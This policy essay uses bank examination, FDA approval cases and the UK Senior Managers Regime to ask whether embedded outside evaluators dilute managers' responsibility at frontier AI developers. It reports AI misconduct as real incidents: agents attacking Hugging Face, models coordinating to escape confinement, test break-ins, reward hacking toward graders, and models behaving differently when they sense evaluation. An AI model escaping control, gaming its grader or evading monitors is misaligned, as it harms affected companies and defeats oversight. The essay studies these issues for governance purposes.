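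In *Federal Deposit Insurance v. Willetts* (2014), a federal trial judge in North Carolina ruled for the managers on every claim. Courts there do not second-guess an honest business decision if managers reached it by a rational process. The examiners had reviewed the managers' process and passed it, so the judge thought it "absurd" for the FDIC to call it irrational. Independent loan reviewers had also found that the bank documented its new loans well.

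In *Fed. Deposit Ins. Corp. v. Rippy* (2015), the Fourth Circuit reversed part of this decision and revived the claims that the bank's officers had been negligent. The 2006 report had given the bank good grades but also criticised its lending, and a state examination in 2007 found that managers had been slow to correct earlier problems. The trial judge had read the bank's ratings as approval. According to JD Supra, a legal news site, the appeal judges relied heavily on an expert for the FDIC, who said the ratings showed that the bank's lending process needed substantial improvement.

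The more serious claim, gross negligence, still failed. ABA Banking Journal (2015), a bankers' trade publication, attributes this to the contradiction between the satisfactory grades and the criticisms that came with them. It makes sense that the grades would matter more for this claim than for ordinary negligence. Gross negligence in North Carolina requires conscious or reckless disregard for others, and a manager with a passing grade can plausibly say he didn't know he was doing anything so bad, though the grade doesn't show that he took ordinary care.

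The directors, unlike the officers, also escaped the negligence claims, but for a reason unrelated to the bank's examiners. A clause in the bank's articles of incorporation protected them, according to the law firm Robinson Bradshaw's *Fourth Circuit Holds Business Judgment Rule Does Not Protect Corporate Officers*.

### Two approvals with opposite results

A supervisor who approves something is more involved than one who grades it, and approval is sometimes a better excuse. Two Supreme Court cases about medical products show this. In both, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved a product that injured a patient, and the patient sued under state law.

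*Wyeth v. Levine* (2009) arose after Diana Levine, a musician, went to a Vermont clinic with a migraine. The clinic injected her with Phenergan, Wyeth's anti-nausea drug. Some of it entered an artery, she developed gangrene, and surgeons amputated her forearm. She argued that the label should have carried a stronger warning about that method of injection. Wyeth replied that the FDA had approved the label.

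The Court sided with Levine. FDA rules let a drug maker strengthen a warning before the agency approves the change, so Wyeth could have strengthened its own. The Court also noted that the FDA had some 11,000 drugs to monitor and that each maker knew more about its own drugs than the agency did. Federal law had always left the maker responsible for its label, even after approval.

*Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) concerned a balloon catheter that burst in Charles Riegel's artery after his doctor inflated it beyond the pressure stated on the label. The FDA had approved the catheter under its strictest procedure, which took an average of 1,200 hours per device. This time the Court sided with the maker. A 1976 statute bars states from imposing safety requirements on devices that differ from the federal ones or add to them, and the Court held that this covers lawsuits too. Medtronic also needed the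 FDA's permission to make changes that affected safety. Patients could still sue a maker that broke the FDA's requirements.

The two cases involved different statutes, and the companies differed in what they could change on their own. A third case, *PLIVA v. Mensing* (2011), helps separate these two factors. It concerned generic drugs, which must carry the same label as the brand-name version.

| | *Wyeth*: brand-name drug | *Riegel*: medical device | *Mensing*: generic drug |
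|---|---|---|---|
| Could the company make the safety change alone? | Yes | No | No |
| Did the statute expressly limit state requirements? | No | Yes | No |
| Could the patient sue over the warning under state law? | Yes | Only if the maker broke federal requirements | No |

The generic makers escaped liability because they could not have changed the label on their own, even though no clause in the statute protected them. Oddly, a patient's right to sue therefore depended on which version of a drug the pharmacist dispensed. The result may also give generic makers less reason to look for new dangers.

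How closely the regulator reviews a product can also matter. In an earlier case about a pacemaker part, also made by Medtronic, the Court let the patient sue despite the 1976 statute. The FDA had cleared that device under a quicker procedure, in which it spent about 20 hours mainly checking whether the device was equivalent to one already on sale.

Approval need not excuse managers if the law leaves them free to make a product safer and doesn't bar claims against them. Legislators writing certification schemes for AI, such as California's SB 813, must decide whether their laws will do the same. A developer that needed permission to release a model but could add safeguards at any time would be in much the same position as Wyeth. If it also needed permission to add a safeguard, it could fairly blame the agency for a delay.

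When a company is relieved of liability, the regulator does not usually become liable instead, so the injured person bears the loss. The FDA did not have to pay Riegel after the Court rejected his claims against Medtronic, and nobody had to pay Gaubert for his shares.

### Personal duties for managers

Civil suits are a weak threat to an executive whose insurer or employer pays, but personal penalties are harder to pass on. After the 2008 crisis, British regulators struggled to punish the heads of failed banks, partly because committees had made the important decisions and each member could blame someone else.

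The Senior Managers Regime, which began at banks in 2016, tries to prevent managers from shifting blame. Each senior manager needs a regulator's approval and has a written statement of his responsibilities. If the bank breaks a rule in his area, the regulator can fine or ban him, but it must prove that he did not take the steps reasonably expected of someone in his position. The original 2013 law would have made the manager prove that he had taken them, but Parliament moved the burden to the regulator in 2016.

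Penalties have been rare. In 2018 the regulators fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, about £642,000 for trying to identify a whistleblower. A 2023 case is more relevant to reasonable steps. When TSB, a retail bank, moved its customers to a new computer system in 2018, many of them could not use their accounts. The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 after finding that he had not done enough to make sure the supplier running the new system was ready.

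Penalties are rare, but the number of fines doesn't show whether this is because managers now take more care, as supporters can argue, or because regulators seldom try to impose them, as critics can argue. In July 2025 the government and the regulators proposed changes to the regime to halve the burden on firms. Most of the changes concerned approvals and paperwork, and they left the duty to take reasonable steps in place.

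The United States has no similar list of named responsibilities, but its banking agencies can act against individuals. The law that the OCC and FDIC quote in their 2026 rule allows a fine of up to $25,000 a day, before adjustment for inflation, for a banker who recklessly engages in an unsafe or unsound practice. The practice must also be part of a pattern of misconduct, cause more than a minimal loss, or benefit the banker. Fines can be much higher if the banker acts knowingly and causes a substantial loss. The agencies can also remove bankers and ban them from the industry.

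One commenter wanted the agencies to stop treating a director's approval of a loan or policy as an unsafe practice unless it breached the director's duties under state law. The agencies refused, because they regard unsafe practice and breach of state-law duties as separate questions. A clause like the one that protected Cooperative's directors may therefore not protect a director from an agency's fine.

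### Can a manager cite the supervisor's silence?

The British test is about what the manager did, so a supervisor's silence can help him only indirectly, as possible evidence that the danger was hard to see or that his plan looked normal to an expert. The strength of that evidence depends on what the supervisor knew and whether it was her job to object.

Suppose the training-run plan that the silent evaluator received had belonged to a senior manager with a bank-style duty to take reasonable steps. He says that she had the plan for three weeks and raised no concern. The regulator would ask whether the plan made it clear that the monitoring covered only part of the run, whether her agreement included monitoring at all, and whether he asked her about it. If he only assumed that she would speak up, his position is similar to that of Abarca, who had not checked enough for himself.

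The manager would do better with an email exchange in which he described the gap, asked whether it was acceptable, and was told yes, with reasons. That would show he had looked for the problem and sought an independent opinion. But it would also show he knew about the gap, so he would still need a good reason for going ahead.

American drug law sets a similar standard. After *Wyeth*, a company could escape liability if there was clear evidence that the FDA would have rejected a stronger warning. In *Merck v. Albrecht* (2019), the Supreme Court explained that the company must show that it fully informed the FDA of the reasons for the warning and that the FDA said it would not approve the change, so the FDA's silence is not enough.

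American banks have no advance guarantee either. A commenter on the 2026 rule asked for a safe harbour, under which a bank that met certain standards would count as prudent. The OCC and FDIC declined to create one and left examiners to judge whether a bank is prudent.

### Liability that nobody enforces

All these duties depend on someone deciding to enforce them. Courts may refuse to let a director blame an examiner, but that refusal has no effect if the agency never sues him. Agencies can choose whom to pursue and settle for less than they might win, and they need not explain publicly why they did not pursue someone. A manager can therefore benefit from a supervisor's silence even though a judge would give it little weight.

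The OCC and FDIC say that the unsafe practices examiners identify in their reports sometimes establish a record for a later penalty. If an examiner tolerated a practice, that record is missing, and the agency's lawyers must build a case without it while the defence cites the examiner's favourable comments, as happened with Cooperative Bank. The lawyers may therefore reasonably prefer an easier case, even if nobody at the agency is trying to protect the examiner.

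But agencies sometimes punish managers for misconduct that the agencies' own staff overlooked. In January 2010, OCC examiners at Wells Fargo knew of 700 whistleblower complaints about employees gaming the bank's sales incentives. A 2017 OCC review found no evidence that the examiners had properly followed these up. By then the public knew that staff had opened huge numbers of accounts without customers' permission, and the OCC had fined the bank $35 million in 2016. In 2020 it banned John Stumpf, the former chief executive, who paid a $17.5 million penalty.

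The OCC penalized Stumpf despite its examiners' failure, though only ten years after the complaints. By 2020, the scandal had already forced him out and embarrassed the OCC, so leniency would have looked worse than admitting that its examiners had been slow. An agency is under much less pressure to punish managers for a weakness that the public has never heard of and that its own examiner once accepted.

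## Who checks frontier AI developers now, and who answers for their risks

The United States has no agency that examines AI developers the way the OCC examines national banks. As of December 2026, developers are subject to a few state laws and to European law, and have made some promises of their own. The outsiders now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI are there at the companies' invitation.

### What the law requires

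California's 2025 Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires each large frontier developer to write, publish and follow a framework for managing the most serious risks of its models. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state (ISE Magazine, *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework*). The law is close to the management-based regulation that Coglianese and Lazer described.

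SB 53 doesn't specify which executive is accountable for the framework, and it gives no outsider the right to inspect the company. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. Anthropic expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, according to Tom's Guide, so the largest fine for one violation would equal at most 0.1 per cent of that amount.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois's SB 315 adds a requirement for an annual outside audit from 2028. The trade publication CIO Dive reported in May, before the governor signed the bill, that its other oversight requirements would be much the same as California's. An annual audit may come too late for a company that trains and uses several new models between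 audits.

Only the European Union's code of practice directly addresses who is responsible inside the company. Under commitment 8 of its safety chapter, developers that sign the code must decide who oversees the most serious risks, who is responsible for managing them day to day, who supports and monitors that work, and who provides assurance that it is effective. Those jobs correspond roughly to the board and the three lines of defence. The code also calls for independent outside evaluators to test many models. Signing is voluntary, but the AI Act behind the code is binding, and the European Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover. However, no European regulator can use the code to fine the responsible executive personally, the way British regulators fined TSB's Carlos Abarca.

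One document can satisfy several of these rules. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* serves as both its published framework under SB 53 and its public summary under the European code. It covers cyberattacks, biological and other weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control over models.

OpenAI's directors also have a duty that does not come from any AI law. When they decide about safety and security, they may consider only the company's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, not the financial interests of stockholders. This is one of 20 concessions that the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained in return for their consent, which OpenAI needed to become a public benefit corporation. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of the restructuring, considers it the most important of the 20. A director who let a dangerous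 training run go ahead to keep up with a competitor could not properly defend that decision by citing investors' interests.

### California's verifiers

On 9 September 2026 California enacted two laws that give AI auditors official status. AB 1405 creates a state registry of auditors, with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, as CIO Dive reports. SB 813 adds a more selective category, the independent verification organisation (IVO), an auditor the state has designated as expert in assessing AI risks. The state's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to decide who qualifies and how an IVO can lose the designation.

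The audits focus more on a developer's management than on its models. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), which reproduces the bill's successive versions, defines them as assessments of the "internal controls, processes, or systems" that a developer needs to comply with state law. An earlier draft would have had auditors check whether the AI system itself met minimum requirements for safety, efficacy, reliability or security. The change resembles the reform of American meat inspection. The framework that SB 53 requires a developer to follow is an obvious candidate for an IVO audit.

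SB 813 explicitly allows companies to develop and release AI in California without an IVO or an audit. The agency must also post a prominent statement that its criteria are not a state endorsement of any AI system. That statement should reduce the risk that people trust an official stamp too much, which was one complaint about the inspection mark on meat.

### Does an audit protect a developer in court?

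It helps a little, and much less than the bill's authors originally planned. Legislators weakened the protection in stages.

| Version of SB 813 | Effect on a claim for injury or property damage |
|---|---|
| Early version | Certification at the time of the injury is a defence to liability |
| Later version | The court presumes that a certified developer took reasonable care, unless the injured person proves otherwise |
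| Enacted law | The fact of an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case |

Suppose a model damages a hospital's computer systems and the hospital sues. Under the early version, a developer with a certificate would have had a defence even if its managers had been careless since receiving it. Under the later version, the hospital could have won, but only by overcoming the presumption in the developer's favour. Under the law as enacted, the court weighs the audit along with the other evidence.

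A developer could cite a good audit much as Cooperative Bank's managers cited their satisfactory rating. A bad audit could presumably be evidence too. If the auditor had told managers about a weak control and they hadn't fixed it, the hospital would want the jury to see the report.

The early version would have seriously diluted management's responsibility, because a certificate would have sharply cut management's share of the blame for any claim it covered. Managers would then have had a strong reason to work for the certificate and much less reason to look for dangers it did not cover. The enacted law leaves most of the blame where it was. Under that law, a developer does not gain immunity by following the new standards and is not automatically liable for failing to meet one.

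### Who should choose the verifier

*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an AI Frontiers essay republished by LawAI, objects to letting developers select and pay the organisations that check them. A verifier that depends on its clients' fees has a financial reason to be lenient. The essay describes the version of SB 813 with a liability shield and treats the bill as having failed, but the objection also applies to the weaker version that passed.

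Supporters of private verification argue that legislators and agencies understand frontier AI less well than the companies building it, and that fixed rules soon go out of date. Gillian Hadfield has proposed "regulatory markets", in which developers must buy oversight from private regulators that the government licenses and holds accountable for safety. Dean Ball, who supports a similar scheme, compares it to bank supervision. Supporters expect competition between verifiers to produce better technical standards than a government office could write.

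Verifiers could also compete by being lenient, so the complaint about fees still stands. SB 813 partly addresses it. An IVO may accept payment at reasonable market rates from the company it assesses, but neither the payment nor its size may depend on the result. The agency must also consider whether the IVO is free from the company's control, and an IVO can lose its designation over conflicts of interest.

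A developer can still hire a different verifier next year. Because a verifier's approval gives little protection in court, developers may have less reason to look for a lenient one, but they may also decide not to hire one at all. Connecticut is testing stronger but still partial protection through a pilot of up to five IVOs, whose certification would help companies in court without shielding them entirely. A federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would require the largest developers to retain a licensed IVO that reports to federal overseers.

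The essay instead proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance. An insurer loses its own money if it misjudges the risk, so it has a better reason to be strict than a verifier does. But insurance can also weaken responsibility, since managers have less to lose when someone else pays for the damage. Insurers can restore some of the incentive to be careful by charging careless companies more or by making them pay the first part of any loss.

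### Promises to let outsiders in

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedding third-party evaluators. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same and to give the evaluators "employee-like access". On 29 September, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI signed a White House accord. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that they pledged to monitor what their systems can do and whether the systems follow human intentions, and to have "an independent external auditor or evaluator" assess their safety practices. The accord also covers internal controls.

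The accord is voluntary, and an auditor can assess a company's practices without working inside it. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests whether models deceive their developers, argued the same day in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that outside visits are not enough. According to the paper, evaluators have mostly tested the finished model shortly before release, and such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident because the trouble arose much earlier in development. Apollo also points out that many risks depend on the controls around a model, such as whether the company's monitors cover every use of it and how the company responds to worrying behaviour. Management makes these decisions, and an evaluator who receives only the finished model can't see them.

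The terms had to be negotiated. Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers published because they feared leaks of trade secrets. By mid-October Anthropic had become more open and was developing three tiers of access, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge publicly. METR is in the highest tier, with similar publication rights and employee-level access.

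On 16 November OpenAI announced four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce, a nonprofit research lab. The table compares some arrangements at the two companies.

| Evaluator and host | Staff and time | Task | Limits on access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people | Risks, incidents and company practices | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories but has no veto |
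| SecureBio at Anthropic | Early stage | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report | Narrow scope | Anthropic must approve |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Whether models try to undermine human control, and whether anyone would notice | OpenAI chooses the staff they speak to and can withhold some information | OpenAI can request redactions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
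| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | The quality of OpenAI's own tests of its models' behaviour | A handful of models and selected tests | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can publish nothing about models used only internally |

METR will also study OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards. METR can set its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI acknowledges that the study is narrower than the survey METR had proposed.

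### Less than an employee's access

OpenAI's arrangements fall short of Altman's promise. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access will not be comparable to an employee's. OpenAI decides whether Transluce can see more. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no agreed standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

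Assessors' tasks matter as much as their access. thezvi complains that none of the four OpenAI assessments checks whether the company keeps its own safety commitments, which is where a bank examiner would start. Transluce comes closest to a bank examiner's work, because it will examine the tests that OpenAI's managers rely on to judge a model's behaviour, much as an examiner might check a bank's own loan reviews. It also hopes for a longer assessment in early 2027 that would include how test results inform decisions to release a model, which would bring it much nearer to examining management.

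One advantage of narrow terms is that they can make clear what an evaluator is not checking. If the silent evaluator's agreement had plainly left out the monitoring of training runs, managers could not reasonably have taken her silence as clearance. The agreement has to be public to make this clear to outsiders too, since people who read that four independent groups are inside OpenAI may assume that somebody is checking everything.

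Apollo and Transluce both obtained the right to explain the limits on their work. Transluce will publish what it asked to see, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Apollo can say how redactions affect its findings. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right essential to the arrangement. The terms were stricter in June, when METR (2026) published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR noted at the top that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had required review and approval of the post.

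OpenAI's principles also call for time to fix problems before assessors publish them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). This is reasonable for a weakness that criminals could use, but it means readers may not hear of a problem until managers can say they have solved it. The assessors' report should therefore state who found the problem and how long the repair took.

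The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive Transluce's full, unredacted findings. Transluce can also complain directly to the committee if executives won't give it what it needs. These reports and complaints may do more to keep management responsible than anything Transluce publishes, because the committee will have the warnings in writing.

None of these terms gives an evaluator the power to stop a training run or a release. The policy writer Leicht wants the government to back embedded evaluators, who would report to officials and have someone to call in an emergency, leaving officials to decide whether to intervene. He concedes that evaluators may become too friendly with their hosts, but thinks the danger is greater while companies can still choose whether to let them in. An official who received such a call and did nothing would also owe an explanation,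 which no official does now.

### Money and conversations

METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, though companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, but OpenAI pays for the computing power and provides the equipment. Anthropic, by contrast, pays Accenture. Tom's Guide reports that a group of evaluators has published an open letter against embedding anyone who has other significant business with the company.

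METR's team at Anthropic is also separate from the METR researchers who work with the company on other projects, and those researchers cannot see the team's work, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. Anthropic withholds the architecture of its models partly because evaluators may also work for its competitors. The company says it generally tries to share such details after an internal review when the risk justifies it.

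Evaluators depend heavily on what employees tell them. If an OpenAI employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. The confirmation rule protects both OpenAI and readers from rumours, but a worried engineer may not want OpenAI involved when she contacts Apollo.

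In October, OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, and Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed that description. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports the dispute.

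Outsiders can't easily tell who is right about the dismissals, but other employees may say less either way. If they do, evaluators will miss more, and managers will have less reason to fear that someone will find what the managers overlooked. Managers could still cite the evaluators' presence after an accident. METR proposed in October that developers allow private interviews with staff.

Even an evaluator with good access may learn less than managers hope. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to ensure test results mean much outside the settings where researchers tested the model. A manager therefore cannot rely on a clean report as proof of safety.

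### Who answered for the summer's incidents

Three researchers from METR and Redwood Research investigated after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. OpenAI first gave them two days on site, then invited them back twice, for six days in total, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.) The researchers had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". One of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. He also said that researchers lacked good ways to understand what many agents are doing together.

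METR called its report a brief investigation of "agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration". To judge whether the managers were to blame, somebody would also have to find out who approved the test, what they knew about the monitoring and whether anyone had objected. METR's proposed method for future investigations includes interviewing employees and studying the training that may have encouraged the behaviour, which would help an investigator learn about those decisions.

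OpenAI (2026) wrote on 4 August that two outside testing partners had found other cases in which a model's activity went beyond a test's intended boundaries. It attributed them to "testing configurations and controls" combined with the growing capabilities of recent models. It added that some cyber tests deliberately use lowered safeguards to find out what a model can do.

That may well be accurate about the causes, but it leaves open whose decision was at fault. An outside tester who runs the test environment is operating a control, and she should answer for setting up the environment badly. But the developer chose to supply a powerful model with lowered safeguards, and it probably knew more than she did about what the model might do. Calling the cause "configuration" is convenient for both, because each can point to the other's part in it.

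Anthropic also brought in an outsider, METR, to investigate break-ins by its own models during tests. But only Anthropic's managers can explain why nobody had noticed that the test environments were open to the internet.

California has blamed management. In November its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. He said the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", and he blamed a culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety and accountability, ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports. OpenAI can contest these allegations, but the suit shows that an official was willing to sue the company even though outside testers had taken part in some of the summer's tests.

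The lawsuit provides little evidence about embedded evaluators, because OpenAI had none when its agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI announced the four assessors in the same week that Bonta sued. If its agents break into another company in 2027, OpenAI could say that independent experts were working in its offices at the time. But its lawyers would also have to address anything those experts had published about information OpenAI refused to show them.

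## What embedding should and should not do at a frontier AI developer

An outside evaluator can't take much responsibility away from managers who have little to begin with. Executives at an AI company who would lose almost nothing if a training run went wrong have little reason to check it carefully, whether or not anyone else does. In the earlier model, adding a supervisor to such a firm halved the number of flaws that escaped.

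Frontier developers are fairly close to that case. They can lose customers, and California is suing OpenAI, but the fines in the new state laws are small for companies of this size. A catastrophe could also do far more damage than any company could pay for. On this argument, a government should get evaluators into the companies quickly and worry about diluting management's responsibility later, when the companies are held more accountable for harm.

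The counterargument is that an embedded evaluator's silence can later become the standard for judging management. A bank examiner works alongside capital rules and accepted ways to value a loan, so an agency can show that a bank was careless even if its examiner said nothing. Training runs have no such measures. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher, told NPR that people haven't worked out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively, and that evaluations get less accurate as systems grow more complex. If a manager has to show that he took reasonable care and no written standard exists, his best evidence may be that the experts in the building saw his plan and didn't object. A competitor can then copy the plan and call it industry practice, even though the evaluator may have said nothing only because she was unsure.

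According to ITPro, OpenAI already says its embedded assessments support its commitments under the White House accord. This claim is fair, since the accord calls for outside assessment, but it shows how readily a company can cite evaluators' presence in its own favour.

For now, the case for embedding evaluators is stronger than the case against it, because preventing an accident this year matters more than denying managers an excuse they might use in five years. The case against will grow stronger as legislators raise the penalties, since managers will then have more to lose and a longer record of plans that nobody opposed. Evaluators can limit the damage with little effort by publishing what they did and did not examine, and what nobody yet knows how to judge. Bank examiners seldom need that last category, but at an AI company it would stop managers from presenting an open question as settled.

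### Where the comparison with banks breaks down

Miles Brundage led OpenAI's policy research and its team preparing for artificial general intelligence. He now leads AVERI, an institute for auditing AI developers that launched in January 2026, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). People who have worked at a developer know where to look, and banking agencies also hire former bankers. But banking agencies have thousands of examiners, while AI oversight has a few small organisations. The policy writer Leicht thinks METR comes closest to being able to do both the embedding and the investigating, and that a government should not depend on one group. METR now works at both Anthropic and OpenAI, so a danger that its staff don't recognise could go unnoticed at both.

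A small pool of assessors is also open to pressures that banking agencies such as the OCC don't face, including takeover offers from the companies they assess. thezvi cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, one of its four assessors, for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned it down. The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* include disclosure of conflicts and cooling-off periods, which help with individual staff members' conflicts of interest but not with a bid for their employer.

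Reuters reported that the companies and evaluators had discussed barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. This would protect trade secrets, but it would shrink an already small pool of people who could be embedded. It would also prevent the kind of comparison between firms that helps bank supervisors notice when one bank is behaving oddly.

An evaluator gets most of her evidence from the company she is judging. A bank examiner also depends on the bank's records, but she has a legal right to them and can demand more if she doubts them. In many cases OpenAI approves each member of an assessor's team, according to Mother Jones. Another measure under discussion was to have employees observe embedded evaluators at work, which would discourage engineers from telling them anything awkward. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to staff who are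 not on the approved list. The hardest disputes concern trade secrets, because the details of how a company trains a model may be both its most valuable secret and the best evidence of what the model has learned to do.

Even complete access to test results might mislead an embedded supervisor. Joint work by Apollo Research and OpenAI showed that a model's awareness of being evaluated affects its behaviour, whereas a loan file stays the same when an examiner opens it. Developers could also prepare a model for tests they have seen. MINT Research reports that Google DeepMind staff have described a test in which "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". This keeps the developer from preparing the model for those prompts, but the model may still recognise that it is being tested.

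The last difference is timing. Bad loans take years to default, which gives examiners several chances to notice them. At an AI company, much of the danger comes before a product exists. The campaign group Not For Private Gain lists decisions that OpenAI's staff made around one dangerous incident: how to test an unreleased model of unknown ability, whether and how to supervise it, what to do when they found models coordinating to escape their confinement, and how soon to resume training. An evaluator who arrives shortly before a release misses all of these decisions.

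The company's own rules may miss some of them too. OpenAI's governance framework covers models it has released, but internal use only in some cases, for risks that arise when a model gets around oversight. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed whether AI agents working inside companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start running on their own without anyone's knowledge or permission. METR designed the assessment to be repeated at intervals, whether or not a company is about to release anything.

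### Who should check, and for whom

Leicht proposes that private evaluators work inside the companies on the government's behalf. They would read internal messages and logs, talk to executives, and investigate incidents when officials asked, but only officials could intervene. He prefers private evaluators partly because the government lacks the expertise and its agencies are still fighting over who controls AI policy. He also thinks employees would stop talking openly around officials.

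This design suits anyone worried about dilution, because managers keep every decision until an official openly takes one away. Its weakness is that officials might make informal requests instead. Leicht expects that, without a new law, the White House would phone a chief executive and ask for something, which he finds objectionable. He would prefer legislation. A company that complied with such a call would be in the position of Gaubert's thrift, which always followed officials' advice but never received an order that someone had to defend.

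*Public vs Private Bodies*, by Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, argues that officials should do more of the checking themselves. It compares auditing arrangements in nine areas, including aviation safety, company accounts and medical software. Public bodies tended to be more involved where the risks were severe and uncertain, safety was costly to verify, the information was sensitive and there were few firms. The paper therefore recommends that public bodies take part directly in the most safety-critical tests, especially those that look inside a model. Under public oversight, private auditors could check a company's governance and security, and run tests that need only a model's answers.

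Stein and colleagues compared who does the checking in each industry but did not measure which arrangements worked, so their comparison is weak support for copying the pattern. Leaving governance to private auditors is also risky, because governance is where an auditor has to criticise the executives who may have hired her. Stein and colleagues expect auditors chosen by the company to be lenient in the hope of being chosen again.

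They divide an audit into devising the method, collecting the evidence and judging it, and this division is more useful for thinking about responsibility. In cybersecurity at American nuclear plants, plant staff and public bodies both collect evidence, but only public bodies judge it. An AI developer could likewise keep collecting most of the evidence about its models without deciding whether that evidence was good enough.

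Any of these designs needs a rule about whom it covers. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that regulation should apply to companies, for example those that spend more than a set amount a year on AI research, rather than to particular models. California's bill SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. That month, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that almost certainly fell below that threshold yet beat many larger ones at coding and mathematics.

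A rule about companies also covers conduct that isn't tied to a single model, such as how a developer protects its safety systems from sabotage by its own staff. Managers also have no reason under such a rule to argue that a dangerous training run was just under the limit. Ball and Ramakrishnan leave open what companies should have to do, so their proposal would work with either strong or weak embedding.

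Another design starts inside the company. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, propose a unit that reports to the board and can review three things:

- the model, including whether tests for dangerous abilities reflect what it can really do;
- the systems around it, such as monitoring, access controls and the response to incidents;
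- the company's governance, including who may approve a release or override a safeguard.

Reviews of the model give the most direct evidence, but they cost the most and go out of date fastest as people find new ways to bypass its safeguards. Governance reviews are cheaper and stay valid longer. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major releases come about every 110 days, so a yearly audit could miss two or three. They favour a permanent head of audit who can bring in outside specialists.

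Internal audit does the most to keep management responsible for the checking. It would also give an embedded evaluator something better to examine than raw plans, because she could test whether the auditors were doing their job, as examiners do at banks. But the auditors would work for the company and may struggle to contradict a powerful founder.

Finally, a developer could be required to argue in writing that a training run is safe. Engineers in dangerous industries call such a document a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) also applies the idea to development, which includes training. OpenAI already prepares safety cases and says, in the announcement thezvi quotes, that the embedded assessments complement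 them.

If a large run could not start or continue without a safety case, managers would have to explain why the monitoring was good enough and could no longer rely on the absence of objections. Their safety case would favour going ahead, so the evaluator should write the best case against the run and not help write the safety case.

### Starting a large training run

Suppose a developer wants to begin a three-month run of reinforcement learning on Monday. The model will attempt thousands of computing tasks and receive a reward for each success. One danger is that it learns to please the grader that gives the reward. Apollo Research and OpenAI jointly found that, as this kind of training progresses, models can increasingly favour the grader's preferences over users' instructions. The company's monitoring covers 80 per cent of the tasks, and extending it to the rest would take two weeks.

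The table shows how a government could divide the work so that managers stay responsible at every level of involvement. "The executive" is a named person with a legal duty to take reasonable steps, as senior managers at British banks have.

| Level | Who decides | Who signs | What the evaluator records | Who can stop the run | Who is penalised if it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observe | The executive | The executive | What she saw and what she could not see | The company, or an official with legal power | The company and the executive |
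| Test | The executive | The executive, after reading the results | Her methods, results and any refused requests | The same | The company and the executive; the evaluator for careless tests |
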